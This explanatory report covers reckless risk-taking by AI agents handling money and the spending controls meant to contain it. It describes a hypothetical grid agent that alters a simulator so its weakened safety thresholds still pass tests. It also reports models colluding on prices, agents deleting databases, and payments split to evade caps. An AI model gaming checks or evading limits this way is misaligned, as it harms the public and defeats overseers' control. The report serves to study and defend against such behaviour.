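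The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied how to bet when only reaching a target matters. Siegrist explains in *How to Gamble If You Must* that when each bet pays even money and the odds are against the player, no strategy has a better chance of success than bold play, which means staking everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. For example, an agent might have €10 million, need €20 million and have a 40 per cent chance of winning each bet. If it stakes everything at once, it has a 40 per cent chance of reaching the target. If it bets €1 million at a time, its chance is only 1.7 per cent, because the more bets it makes at these odds, the more likely its losses are to outweigh its wins.

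The theorem is fairly narrow. *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* notes that bold play may not be best if the chance of winning depends on how much money the gambler has.

When the odds are favourable and there is plenty of time, a series of small bets is more likely to reach a target than one large bet. In *How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry*, Ekhad and Zeilberger (2011) consider a gambler who has $100, wants $200 and has a 60 per cent chance of winning each bet. Staking everything at once succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Staking about a tenth of the money each time succeeds 99.99 per cent of the time, but takes 45 rounds on average.

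A deadline removes that option. To find the best stake, Ekhad and Zeilberger work backwards from the last round. If f(i, T) is the best chance of reaching the target with i dollars and T rounds left, then for this coin

f(i, T) = the highest value, over all allowed stakes x, of 0.6 f(i + x, T − 1) + 0.4 f(i − x, T − 1)

With one or two rounds left, the gambler with $100 can do no better than stake everything, which gives a 60 per cent chance of reaching $200. With three rounds left, the best opening stake is $50, and the chance rises to 64.8 per cent. A gambler who has fallen to $50 with two rounds left can reach $200 only by staking everything twice, which ends in ruin 64 per cent of the time. The coin is as favourable as before, and with no deadline the same gambler could reach $200 almost every time.

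Investment models show the same effect in a more extreme form. *The Kelly growth optimal strategy with a stop-loss rule* (2013) describes Browne's solution for an investor who wants the best chance of reaching a target by a deadline. If the investor is still short, the best risky position grows without limit as the deadline approaches. An investor with half the target and almost no time left still has nearly a 50 per cent chance if they can borrow enough for an enormous bet. With a cap on borrowing, that chance falls to zero. *Portfolio Choice with Competing Precautionary and Accumulation Goals* (2026) caps positions to rule out this last-minute gambling.

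### Losses that nobody measures

An agent can also take a reckless risk because its objective leaves out the loss. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical utility that uses a coding agent to maintain its grid software. The utility rewards the agent for reducing outages and for passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that the software still passes. The outage count falls while the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises.

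Suppose the grid has 20 shutdowns a year that cost €100,000 each, and looser thresholds prevent 18 of them, saving €1.8 million a year. The looser thresholds also add a 1 per cent chance each year of a blackout that costs €1 billion, an average loss of €10 million a year. The outage record improves by 90 per cent, but the public is €8.2 million a year worse off on average. There is a 95 per cent chance that five years will pass without the blackout, and by then the utility may have given the agent more to do.

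Delayed losses can disappear from the score in the same way. If the ministry scores the boiler agent on the day it signs a contract, Bid B earns €2 million and Bid A earns €1 million. The supplier's collapse comes months later and doesn't affect the score.

Giving the agent some stake in the real result helps only partly. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models an agent that values both its firm's profit and a score from an unauthorised task. Whenever the agent diverts capacity to that task, it weighs the profit lost on the next unit of capacity against the gain in its score.

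Marklund and colleagues go further and prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective based only on outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractical amount of information about what they value. The designers can fix any gap in the objective once they find it, but there are too many possible gaps to list. Random actions do little harm in this model, and an agent with suitably limited abilities can be useful.

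The main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. That is a strong assumption, since anyone who knows that a blackout in one city is bad can infer that a blackout in the next city is too. The paper also argues, but only for a simplified case, that the information needed would still be enormous if similar outcomes were grouped. The theorem is a good reason not to trust a very capable agent with a simple outcome score, but it doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is with the agents that utilities might buy today.

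### Does the system have to be an optimiser?

A system whose instructions leave out some losses can do damage even if it doesn't optimise. The DOGE contract tool, for example, marked hospital internet services for cancellation simply by applying its instructions. The same omission is more dangerous in an optimising system, which searches through many possible actions, because actions with uncounted losses will tend to score well.

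An instruction to meet a target can also cause trouble on its own. A spreadsheet that ranks bids by their chance of saving €2 million will put Bid B first. Calculating the best stake for every budget and number of rounds is harder, but an agent that is behind near a deadline may have only one option that can still meet the target.

A system will usually stake its whole budget repeatedly only if it maximises an average when making each decision, or was trained to maximise one. A programmer could write the same policy as a fixed rule, but most people would notice what was wrong with it.

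Limited liability requires the most reasoning from the system, which must plan ahead and recognize that losses beyond its budget won't affect it. Training could also instil reckless risk-taking by trial and error, if it never penalized the system for the excess loss. In a small, informal trial of the three-round coin game by Jarne Ornia and colleagues, three reasoning models chose the golden coin when told to compute for as long as they needed, and the silver coin when told to answer fast. If that pattern holds more widely, a ministry that replaces its agent's model with a more capable one could get a more reckless agent, even with the same instructions.

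## Do current AI models take reckless risks with money?

Researchers have given language models money, usually simulated, and counted how often the models lost all of it. When small, older models could choose their own bets, they often gambled until they went bankrupt. Newer models have run simulated companies for a year or more, and several of the top earners in one run went bankrupt in another.

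### A slot machine that loses money

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, gave six language models $100 each to play a simulated slot machine. Each bet had a 30 per cent chance of paying three times the stake, so each dollar bet returned 90 cents on average, and the best strategy was to stop immediately. The researchers use "addiction" to mean a pattern of behaviour, such as raising bets after a loss, and do not claim that the models crave anything.

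Each model played 1,600 games in which every bet was $10 and another 1,600 in which it chose each bet, from $5 to $100. The researchers also tried every combination of five additions to the prompt: a request that the model set its own target, an instruction to maximise its reward, a suggestion that there was a hidden pattern, the payout, and the odds.

| Model | Bankrupt with fixed $10 bets | Bankrupt with self-chosen bets |
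|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% |

All six models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so these rates are weak evidence about the models a ministry would buy today. The conditions that raised the rates are more informative.

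Some of the increase follows directly from larger bets. A model that bets $10 at a time has to lose at least ten bets to go bankrupt, but a model that bets everything can go bankrupt in one. About two-fifths of the games in which Gemini went bankrupt ended on a large first bet.

Three of the models played again with the same maximum bet under both rules, to separate the effect of bet size from the effect of being free to choose it. One rule required every bet to be the maximum, and the other allowed any bet up to it. With a $70 maximum, the average bankruptcy rate was 7 per cent when the bet was fixed and 53 per cent when the models could choose. With a $10 maximum, the rates were 3 per cent and 10 per cent. Models that could choose made smaller bets but played for longer. At the $70 maximum, Gemini played about three rounds when the bet was fixed and went bankrupt in 20 per cent of games.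 When it could choose, it bet $48 on average, played about six rounds and went bankrupt in 62 per cent of games.

This result depends heavily on the prompt, and the games behind it used all five prompt additions. With the plain prompt, the two GPT models never went bankrupt under either rule, and Gemini went bankrupt more often when the bet size was fixed at two of the four maximum bets. Large compulsory bets also made some models less likely to play. GPT-4o-mini placed a bet in only 36 per cent of the games with a fixed $70 stake.

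### The decision after a loss

Lee and colleagues then gave Llama 3.1 8B more control over its bets, one step at a time. The model went bankrupt in 2 per cent of games when every bet was $70, 5 per cent when it picked one bet of up to $70 at the start and had to keep to it, and 85 per cent when it could pick a new bet every round. Raising the maximum to $100 made no further difference.

Under the first rule, a model that lost $70 would have had to bet its last $30 to continue, and it usually stopped. When it could change the bet, it always kept playing after its first loss, for about 16 rounds, betting $31 on average. Continuing to play a game that loses money on average ruins the player. The $70 cap didn't prevent this because nothing limited the number of bets.

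The models' written reasoning often mentioned winning back losses, and some of it treated random results as a trend. In one reply, Claude 3.5 Haiku treated three losses in a row as a sign of "a potential cold streak", although the rounds were independent.

In a separate test with a $70 maximum, the models lost everything less often when the prompt explained that the game lost money on average and that stopping at once was best. With self-chosen bets, Gemini's bankruptcy rate fell from 32 per cent to 2 per cent, Gemma's from 15 per cent to zero, and Llama's from 82 per cent to 47 per cent.

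The researchers also looked for signs of risk-taking inside Llama and Gemma. The models' internal activity just before a bet was a weak warning signal, explaining between 7 and 27 per cent of the variation in the share of its balance a model staked, after allowing for the balance and the round. The researchers could also make both models bet more by adding the pattern of activity that distinguished their bold bets from their cautious ones.

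### What happens when models set their own targets

The slot machine tests whether a model will play a losing game, but not how much it likes a wide spread of results. A second experiment came closer to measuring risk attitude. Each round, the model could leave with its money or choose one of three gambles. In the version for Llama and Gemma, these were:

- a 10 per cent chance of getting back nine times the stake
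- a 25 per cent chance of 3.6 times the stake
- a 50 per cent chance of 1.8 times the stake

All three lose 10 per cent on average, so a model that prefers the first is accepting a wider spread for nothing in return.

The six models went bankrupt in about 19 per cent of these games. When prompted to set their own target, they went bankrupt in 36 per cent and chose the riskiest gamble more often. Instructing them to maximise reward did not have this effect here. The increase varied widely between models, with GPT-4o-mini's rate rising from 16 to 50 per cent and Gemma's staying at about 11 per cent.

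Dubins and Savage's work on targets would predict part of this change, since the odds are unfavourable. But the models also raised their targets during play, and a target that keeps rising does not provide a stopping point. Even if only explicitly stated targets are counted, the models did this in 25 to 37 per cent of games with the target-setting prompt and in almost none without it.

Bet size mattered more here than in the slot-machine tests. With fixed stakes, the bankruptcy rate rose from 5.8 per cent at $10 a round to 46.5 per cent at $70. Choosing risky gambles and continuing to play were also separate problems. Without the target prompt, Gemini chose the riskiest gamble in 88 per cent of its decisions and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2 per cent, yet Claude still went bankrupt in 21 per cent of games.

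### Is risk attitude a fixed trait of a model?

A model may lose money because it misjudges a risk, or because it recognises the risk and takes it anyway. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, tried to separate these two causes. They gave three tasks to 100 people and six newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3-Max and Grok 4. The tasks were to steer a drone through hidden winds, decide how urgently a patient needed care, and divide money among assets with low, medium and high volatility.

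In each task, the model or person rated the danger from 0 to 100. The researchers sorted the decisions into five categories, from most cautious to most aggressive, and fitted a curve showing how decisions changed as the perceived danger rose. A model with a higher curve takes more risk at the same perceived danger.

Five of the six models ranked in the same order in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest of all six in drone navigation but the most cautious with patients and investments, so the researchers found perfect agreement only by leaving it out. A buyer who had tested Grok 4 only on navigation would have wrongly expected it to be bold with money.

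Only the ranking of models by caution was stable across tasks. The level of danger at which a model became cautious varied, as did how sharply it reacted to rising danger. A ministry could use such a test to learn which of two models is usually more cautious, but not whether either is cautious enough to award a boiler contract.

The models' risk attitudes also fell within a narrow band, while the people ranged from very cautious to very aggressive. Sun and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback pulls models towards an average. The study compared only six models with 100 people, but if the pattern holds, agents from different companies may be less diverse than their number suggests.

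Instructions can also change a model's behaviour a great deal. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, Dubedy (2026) had GPT-4.1 play slot machines as a rich, middle-income or poor person. The "poor" player started with $50 and played an average of 37.4 rounds out of a maximum of 50, while the "rich" player started with $10,000 and played an average of 1.1. The prompts largely explain this, since they told the poor player to take calculated risks and the rich one to avoid unnecessary risk. Because a sentence that any official could write can make the same model bold or cautious, a safety test has to use the instructions the model will have at work.

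### Running a company for a year

Running a simulated business is closer to managing a budget. The agent makes hundreds or thousands of linked decisions, and a good player can usually make a profit. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models ¥100,000 each to run online shops for a simulated year, with five attempts per model. Most of the researchers work for Alibaba, which makes some of the models they ranked.

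| Model | Average final assets (thousand yuan) | Standard deviation (thousand yuan) | Bankrupt runs | Share of purchasing money paid to fraudulent suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,431 | 314 | 0 of 5 | 18.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 805 | 188 | 0 of 5 | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 702 | 689 | 2 of 5 | 16.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 259 | 111 | 0 of 5 | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 258 | 266 | 2 of 5 | 15.0% |

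Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 had almost the same average, but Opus 4.6 went bankrupt in two of its five runs and Opus 4.7 never did. GPT-5.5 finished third on average despite also going bankrupt in two runs. Across all 18 models, ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy.

Some of these failures came from poor bookkeeping rather than risk-taking. A run ended when the bank account had been overdrawn for ten mornings in a row. On 66 of the 177 overdrawn mornings, the agent had enough money in its online sales wallet to cover the shortfall but had not transferred it. Two of GPT-5.5's runs look more like overcommitment, because they failed on day 17, before any sales revenue was available.

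A large cash reserve protected a business but slowed its growth. Among the 14 models that never went bankrupt, the two highest earners kept the smallest average reserves. A shop owner might accept less protection in exchange for faster growth, but a water utility that needs cash for emergency repairs probably shouldn't.

The fraud figures matter more for procurement. About a quarter of the suppliers were fraudulent, and GPT-5.6 Sol made the largest profit while ranking 16th of 18 at avoiding them. The fraud didn't wipe out its profit because most scams either raised the price to a level that some honest suppliers also charged or delivered only part of the goods. A ministry that paid almost a fifth of its purchasing budget to fraudsters would cause a scandal even if it stayed under budget.

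Results varied even more in a simulated software company. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave each of 16 models three attempts to run the company for 500 days, starting with $1 million, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. Claude Fable 5 reached $12.6 million in its best run and went bankrupt in another. GPT-5.6 Sol reached $11.3 million once and went bankrupt twice, both times at around day 190. Claude Opus 4.8 was the only other model to finish any run with more than the initial $1 million, and it also had a bankruptcy.

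Chen and colleagues plot the cash in every run, but their results table gives final cash only for each model's best run, which favors models that gamble. Averages can favor them too. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt in two of its three runs, but its average is still $3.8 million if those bankruptcies count as zero. Qwen 3.7 Max survived all three runs but never finished with more than $365,000, so someone choosing by expected value would pick Sol. Counting a bankruptcy as zero also leaves out any unpaid debts, which is how limited liability can make a reckless agent look good.

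A simple program with fixed prices and a few rules finished with $15.8 million, more than any of the AI agents. The researchers had tuned it on the same simulator, so it would probably do worse in an unfamiliar market. Its result still shows that the agents' losses were avoidable in the simulated market.

In both simulators, every attempt by a model began in the same simulated world. Most of the difference between runs that made a lot of money and runs that ended in bankruptcy therefore came from the model's own choices, and one good run is poor evidence that the next will go well. Other tests also found that few models did well every time. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), only three of 12 models consistently finished a simulated year with more than their initial $200,000.

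Newer models have done better at a simpler business. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, in which agents start with $500 and run a simulated vending machine for a year. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515 over five runs, with a reported spread of ±$1,074. Profit again does not measure harm to others. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in a version where models ran competing machines, they coordinated prices by email, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then undercut it.

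### Trials with real money

Tests with real money have been small. Futurism reports that in a trial at the Wall Street Journal, Claude ran a vending kiosk with $1,000 and ruined the business by buying items including a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that staff at Anthropic's offices talked an earlier Claude shopkeeper into steep discounts. Companies bidding for public contracts would have much stronger reasons to try to talk an AI system into favorable terms.

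Andon Labs has since given a Claude-based agent $100,000 and a company credit card to run a shop in San Francisco. The company has also let AI models start online businesses. One business, which sells funeral programmes, had made two sales and lost $503, according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Small losses are normal for a new business, so they are not evidence of recklessness.

Agents can also cause trouble without spending money. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some government sites.

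### What gambling tests can predict about a public budget

The gambling experiments suggest that a ministry check whether a savings target makes its agent choose riskier bids, and how the agent responds to a loss. If a boiler supplier falls behind, for example, the agent might keep making advance payments to rescue the contract. Nobody has shown that models which chase losses at a slot machine also do this with contracts, but testing it would take little effort.

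A good result at the slot machine is much weaker evidence of safety. An agent that maximises expected value would never go bankrupt in Lee and colleagues' games, because it would leave at once. The same agent would choose Bid B and would stake an entire fund on every round of a favourable coin game. To detect that kind of recklessness, a test has to include an option with a better average outcome but a small chance of disaster, and neither of their games does. The games also let the agent leave, but a ministry whose schools need boilers can't avoid spending money.

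The business simulations offer a positive return but have too few runs to measure rare failures. A model with a 45 per cent chance of bankruptcy would still survive five runs in a row about 5 per cent of the time. A one-year simulation may also be too short to include a recession or a supplier's failure. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) tests models for longer, having them manage a consumer lender's finances through 11 simulated years of expansion and recession. Even 11 years would usually miss a once-in-a-century flood. In all these simulations, the worst result for the agent is that its own company closes, whereas a bad decision about a reservoir or a hospital contract can cost other people far more than the agent's whole budget.

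## How do spending limits work, and what do they miss?

A spending limit caps how much money a system may commit per transaction, over a period or in total. Governments set similar limits for their own officials long before software could spend money, and those older rules cover more than amounts.

### Limits on officials

A US federal agency can spend only from an appropriation, permission from Congress to use a sum of money. The agency uses up part of that sum when it makes a commitment, such as signing a contract, even if it pays months later. According to GAO's *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2006), a handbook from the audit office of Congress, the agency must charge each commitment to an appropriation that fits its purpose, time and amount. Graduate School USA, which trains government staff, describes these as three tests: Congress must have provided money for that purpose,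 the need must arise in the period the money covers, and enough must be left. For example, an appropriation for heating schools in 2026 can't pay for buses, or for boilers that won't be needed until 2030.

The Antideficiency Act forbids officials to commit money before Congress appropriates it, or to commit more than Congress has appropriated. According to GAO's *Antideficiency Act*, officials who break the law can lose their jobs, pay fines or go to prison, and the agency head must report the violation to the president and Congress. These penalties cannot deter an AI agent, so they have to deter the people who deploy it.

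In the United Kingdom, HM Treasury must consent to all spending by departments, but it delegates most decisions. Each department has a letter setting limits below which it can decide for itself. HM Treasury's *DAO 02/26 letter* (2026) explains how to apply these limits. A department must count the cost of a project over its whole life, including tax. If a contract lets the department order more later, it must count the maximum it could order. If several limits apply, it must use the lowest.

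Some spending needs Treasury consent whatever its size:

- Novel spending is new to the organisation. Military equipment is routine for the Ministry of Defence but would be novel for the Department for Transport.
- Contentious spending includes payments with a high risk of fraud, or ones that people may see as rewarding failure.
- Repercussive spending sets a precedent or creates pressure to spend elsewhere in government.

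The government is loosening the numerical limits. The Office for Value for Money's *Reforming the spending control and accountability framework* announces higher limits for most departments in 2026-27. Under HM Treasury's *Reforms to spending control and accountability framework* (2026), the Treasury will examine fewer individual cases and more of the departments' own procedures. The threshold for novel, contentious and repercussive spending is still £0.

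### Which of these rules can software check?

| Rule | What software can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Whether enough money is left | Which purchases count as one project |
| Time | Whether the appropriation is still open | Whether the need belongs to this period |
| Purpose | Whether the account code matches | Whether the purchase serves the purpose |
| Whole-life cost | Whether the estimate is under the limit | Whether the estimate is realistic |
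| Novel | Whether the department has bought this before | Whether Parliament would expect it to ask |
| Contentious or repercussive | Whether the case is on a list of examples | How other people will react |

GAO found that the Architect of the Capitol, the office that maintains the buildings of Congress, had paid more for a passenger vehicle than the law allowed. Software could have caught that by comparing the price with the legal limit. GAO also had to decide whether money for police buildings and security could pay for the vehicle's emergency lights and radios. It concluded that the money could be used this way, but nobody could have determined that from the price.

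HM Treasury has a procedure that would suit an agent. Where a law requires its approval, it can approve in advance all spending that meets detailed, objective criteria, and then examine a sample of cases. A ministry could let the boiler agent act alone on purchases that meet such criteria and send everything else to a person. The ministry might not need consent to use the agent, because the Treasury encourages new technology and doesn't always treat a new way of delivering a service as novel.

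### Four kinds of cap

A per-transaction cap limits each payment but not the total. Under a $10,000 cap, an agent that makes 10,000 payments a day could still spend $100 million a day. In the slot-machine experiments, a cap on each bet likewise did not stop a model from betting until it went bankrupt.

A cumulative cap limits total spending, and a rate cap limits how much the agent can spend in an hour or a day. A per-recipient cap limits how much any one supplier can receive. Suppose the boiler agent may spend €100,000 per payment, €1 million a day, €5 million per supplier and €20 million in total. If a fault makes it pay one fraudulent supplier repeatedly, and staff take three days to notice, the loss is at most €3 million. If they never notice, the supplier cap stops the payments at €5 million. If the fault affects payments to every supplier, the agent could lose the full €20 million in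 20 days.

If the daily cap resets at midnight, the agent can spend €2 million within a few minutes, half on each side of midnight. A cap on spending in any 24-hour period prevents this. A per-recipient cap also has to treat companies with the same owner as one recipient. Otherwise, a supplier with five subsidiaries could receive €25 million, subject only to the overall cap.

None of these caps is reliable if it exists only as an instruction to the model. A language model can misread an instruction, and a bidder may persuade it to make an exception. It is safer to give the model no access to the bank account and have it submit payment requests to a separate program, which checks the limits and either pays or refuses. The model must not be able to change that program, its limits or its record of past spending.

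Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, proposes a design for large organisations based on this separation, but has not yet tested it. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, makes an economic case for limits of this kind, arguing that agents become useful in finance as people find more actions they can safely delegate, which is a different goal from maximising agents' freedom.

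### Checks before execution on the stock market

Stockbrokers already have to check automated orders before sending them. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced what people usually call the market access rule, which covers US brokers with direct access to an exchange. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a broker's controls must be reasonably designed to:

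- reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset total
- reject orders with an abnormal price or size, judged one at a time or over a short period
- reject apparent duplicates
- let only approved people use the trading systems
- send reports of completed trades to monitoring staff immediately

The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of the financial checks. It must review the whole system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply.

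Most of this would also apply to the boiler agent. The payment program could reject a second payment for the same invoice, or a payment for a boiler at ten times the usual price. The ministry would set the limits, rather than the company that sold it the agent.

The rule does not give brokers a formula for the limits. SEC staff wrote in 2014 that setting them takes the "exercise of reasonable business judgment", according to a legal summary on Mondaq. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a summary of inspections by the brokers' industry regulator, reports that some firms set limits too high to be useful for their business, or raised them for a day and did not lower them again. Others exempted certain types of order or let an exchange choose the limits. The rule was in force when Knight Capital's unconnected limit failed to stop its losses.

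FINRA recommends testing whether a block stops an order. It also distinguishes hard blocks, which nobody can override at the time, from soft blocks, which staff can release after recording a reason. An agent's payment program could use both, with a hard block on the total and a soft block on an unusual price.

### Putting a price on each action

A fixed cap treats a €9,000 payment to an established supplier the same as a €9,000 payment to an unknown one. Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, proposes a control that prices the risk of each action, as an insurer would. Chen, a researcher in risk management and insurance, calls it the Actuarial Action Interface. It works in five steps:

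1. The model proposes an action, and the interface converts it to a standard form without asking the model to explain.
2. The interface puts the action into one of seven classes. Each class has a fixed safe default, the lower-risk action to take if the interface refuses the original.
3. It calculates a price, equal to the estimated extra loss compared with the safe default, plus a safety margin.
4. If the remaining reserve covers the price, the interface deducts it and issues a permit. Otherwise it takes the safe default.
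5. Before the action runs, the interface checks that the permit matches it and that the relevant data haven't changed. If they have, it calculates a new price or takes the safe default.

| Class | Example | Safe default |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | View an order | Run it |
| Adding a record | Save an internal note | Run it |
| Small payment | Issue a coupon below the cap | Run it |
| Changing a record | Update an address | Record what would have changed |
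| Destroying data | Delete a database table | Log the proposal |
| Large payment | Issue a refund above the cap | Draft it for a person to approve |
| Commitment to an outsider | Book a flight | Pass it to a person and pause |

Actions in the first three classes cost nothing. Any action that binds an outsider belongs in the last class, whatever its value, so the interface would put even a small boiler contract there.

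Suppose the agent has a reserve of 1,000 and proposes an action priced at 300. If the interface approves it, the reserve falls to 700 and stays there even if nothing goes wrong. An agent can therefore use up its reserve without causing any loss.

In return, the interface offers a guarantee. If the chance that a loss exceeds its price is at most α₁ for the first action, α₂ for the second and so on, and these chances add up to no more than α, then

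probability that total losses never exceed total prices ≥ 1 − α

Suppose the ministry accepts a 5 per cent chance that at least one of 100 actions is priced too low. If it divides that chance equally among the actions, each price has to cover the loss from its action 99.95 per cent of the time. The ministry would then need to know the size of a 1-in-2,000 loss for each kind of action, and few ministries have bought boilers often enough to know that figure for boiler purchases.

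### The four settings and the live test

Chen tested the interface on simulated customer refunds, on recordings of GPT-4o handling retail and airline customers, and on proposals from three models working on a database. The main measure was the reserve needed before the interface released half of the agents' authority, meaning a weighted share of the actions they proposed.

| Setting | Cases | Reserve needed |
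|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 5 scenarios | 289 |
| Retail | 30 recordings | 576 |
| Airline | 30 recordings | 1,014 |
| Database | 360 recordings | 6,457 |

The database needed 22 times as much reserve as the refunds. Chen says this is because the database's worst actions are the hardest to undo, since nobody can restore a deleted table without a backup. The exact ratio is less certain, because the paper elsewhere gives the database figure as above 8,000, the highest reserve tested.

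The refund simulation offers the best comparison with an ordinary cap. A fixed cap released 75 per cent of the agent's authority, and the average loss was $287. The interface, with a reserve of 700, released 77 per cent, and the loss was $147. The database results show that the method can be sensitive to the size of the reserve. With a reserve of 6,250, no agent deleted a table and the average loss was $227. With a reserve of 6,500, the agents made a destructive change in 53 per cent of cases and the loss rose to $947.

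Chen then connected three models to a real database and gave them two tasks. One was to remove a table that looked unused but wasn't, a mistake that Chen valued at $1,350. The other was to clear out old rows, where a mistake cost $700. With a reserve of 500, the interface prevented the loss in all 30 runs. But both harmful actions cost more than 500, so a simple ban would have worked equally well. With a reserve of 6,500, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-mini deleted the table in all five of their runs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 deleted it in two of its five.

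The models also kept making risky proposals after a refusal, averaging between 1 and 2.4 more with the smaller reserve. GPT-5.4-mini was the most persistent on one task and the least persistent on the other, so a ministry could not rely on a general ranking of models by persistence.

### Who sets the prices?

The interface depends on accurate loss estimates, but Chen's tests provide little evidence that its estimates are accurate. Chen chose the loss values in the refund and database settings. In the airline and retail settings, the losses came from the same prices that the interface charged, so those tests could not show whether the prices were right. Chen has not yet tested the main assumption behind the guarantee by comparing prices with losses in cases set aside for that purpose.

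Some of the prices also look odd. In the live test, the $700 mistake used about 5,750 units of reserve and the $1,350 mistake about 6,400, so a loss nearly twice as large used only 11 per cent more reserve. In a separate set of tests, deleting a table was priced at 1,000.

The refund simulation counted the harm of wrongly refusing a customer as well as the harm of wrongly paying one. Chen included wrongful refusals because an agent that refused everything would otherwise have looked perfect. Refusing most requests still produced the lowest reported loss, $13, which came with a reserve of 100 or less, when the interface released only a fifth of the agent's authority. Assigning more harm to each wrongful refusal could have reversed that result. A ministry would face the same choice when deciding how much harm to assign to a school going a week without heating.

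### Split payments and shared budgets

An agent can get around a per-transaction cap by splitting a payment, and may do so only because it retries a refused payment in smaller pieces. In one of Chen's tests, the interface refused a $500 refund because it required 675 units and the reserve was 500. Ten $50 coupons for the same customer were each small enough to use none of the reserve, so the customer could still receive $500.

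Chen's remedy is to add up everything a merchant gives one customer over a rolling period. If the total is E dollars, the price is

1.5 × (E − 50), or zero if E is 50 or less

The interface then charges 1.5 × 450 = 675 for ten coupons, the same as for the refund. But it still charges nothing for the first coupon and 75 for each later one, so with a reserve of 500 it would approve seven coupons, worth $350 in total, before refusing the eighth. Chen therefore has the interface calculate the charge for the whole bundle before it releases any coupons. That works if the agent proposes the coupons together, but if it decides on them one at a time over several days, the interface can only limit the loss to $350.

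An agent can also be undercharged if the interface misclassifies an action. In another test, the interface charged 230 units instead of 1,000 for a command to delete a table because it treated the command as an ordinary message to an outside system. Chen fixed this by making the interface read the command inside the message, but the fix covers only the patterns in the test. A ministry would face a similar problem with a contract change made in the text of an email.

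Agents that share a budget can overspend it if they check the balance at the same time. If two agents both read a balance of €100,000 and each commits €80,000, both payments pass the check and the ministry overspends by €60,000. To prevent this, the payment program has to check the balance and deduct the money in a single step, as Chen's interface does, so that the second agent finds only €20,000 left. Giving each agent its own budget also avoids the conflict, but 50 agents with €1 million each can spend €50 million, so someone still has to limit the total. FINRA found that some brokers relied on several separate controls and failed to consider them together.

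### A limit that nobody enforced

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, describe software that runs AI agents within declared limits on attempts, computing and time. Its purpose is to tell whoever pays for a job the most it could use before it starts. A job has several steps, each with a maximum number of attempts, and a failure can send work back to an earlier step for another round. If the job allows R extra rounds, then

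maximum attempts = (1 + R) × the sum of the steps' maximums

A job with five steps, four attempts per step and two extra rounds can take at most 60 attempts. The limit on rounds has to apply to the whole job. If each step had its own limit, two steps could keep sending work back to each other forever.

Bhardwaj and colleagues proved that such limits would hold, then found that their software was not enforcing one of them. All 69 jobs in their catalogue declared a time limit. The software displayed and recorded each limit but checked it against the clock only before each attempt, so an attempt that had already started could run past it. One job with a limit of 120 seconds ran for more than 300, until an unrelated default setting stopped it.

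This fault had hidden a second one, which was that the time limits were too short for real AI agents. In 65 of the 69 jobs, the limit was 60 seconds for up to ten attempts, an average of six seconds each. The demonstration program used in testing needed 0.4 seconds per attempt, so every test passed. Real agents took a median of 48 seconds per attempt, and a quarter of their attempts took more than 72. Once the software enforced the limits, it would have stopped many of those jobs during a real agent's first attempt and left the rest little time for a second.

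Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the software to stop an attempt that runs out of time and recalculated the limits from measured times. The final check on the agent's work has its own time allowance, so a job can still take up to twice its declared limit. They also recommend asking which test would fail if someone deleted the code that enforces a limit. If none would, the limit may have no effect. A ministry could check its boiler agent the same way by switching off a spending limit in a test system and seeing whether anyone notices.

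### What caps miss

A cap limits how much money an agent spends but doesn't check whether the right recipients get it. Suppose the boiler agent has €40 million for 400 schools and buys boilers only for the 200 whose applications are easiest to read. It could stay within every cap while leaving the other 200 schools without heating. A per-recipient cap might make the allocation less fair if it set the same maximum for a school with 50 pupils and one with 2,000.

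A fixed cap ignores the harm of not paying, so an agent that pays nothing satisfies every cap. If it wrongly refuses to pay for a school's heating oil, the supplier may stop deliveries, and waiting for a person to approve the payment may take too long. Chen's pricing can account for this in principle, because it subtracts the loss that the safe default would cause. If leaving the school without heat is worse than the risk of a wrong payment, the price should be low. But someone has to estimate the harm of not paying.

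An agent that has used its monthly budget by the 20th can't repair a pipe that bursts on the 21st. The ministry could keep a separate emergency reserve, with a person on call to release it. Even the Antideficiency Act lets agencies accept voluntary services in emergencies that threaten lives or property.

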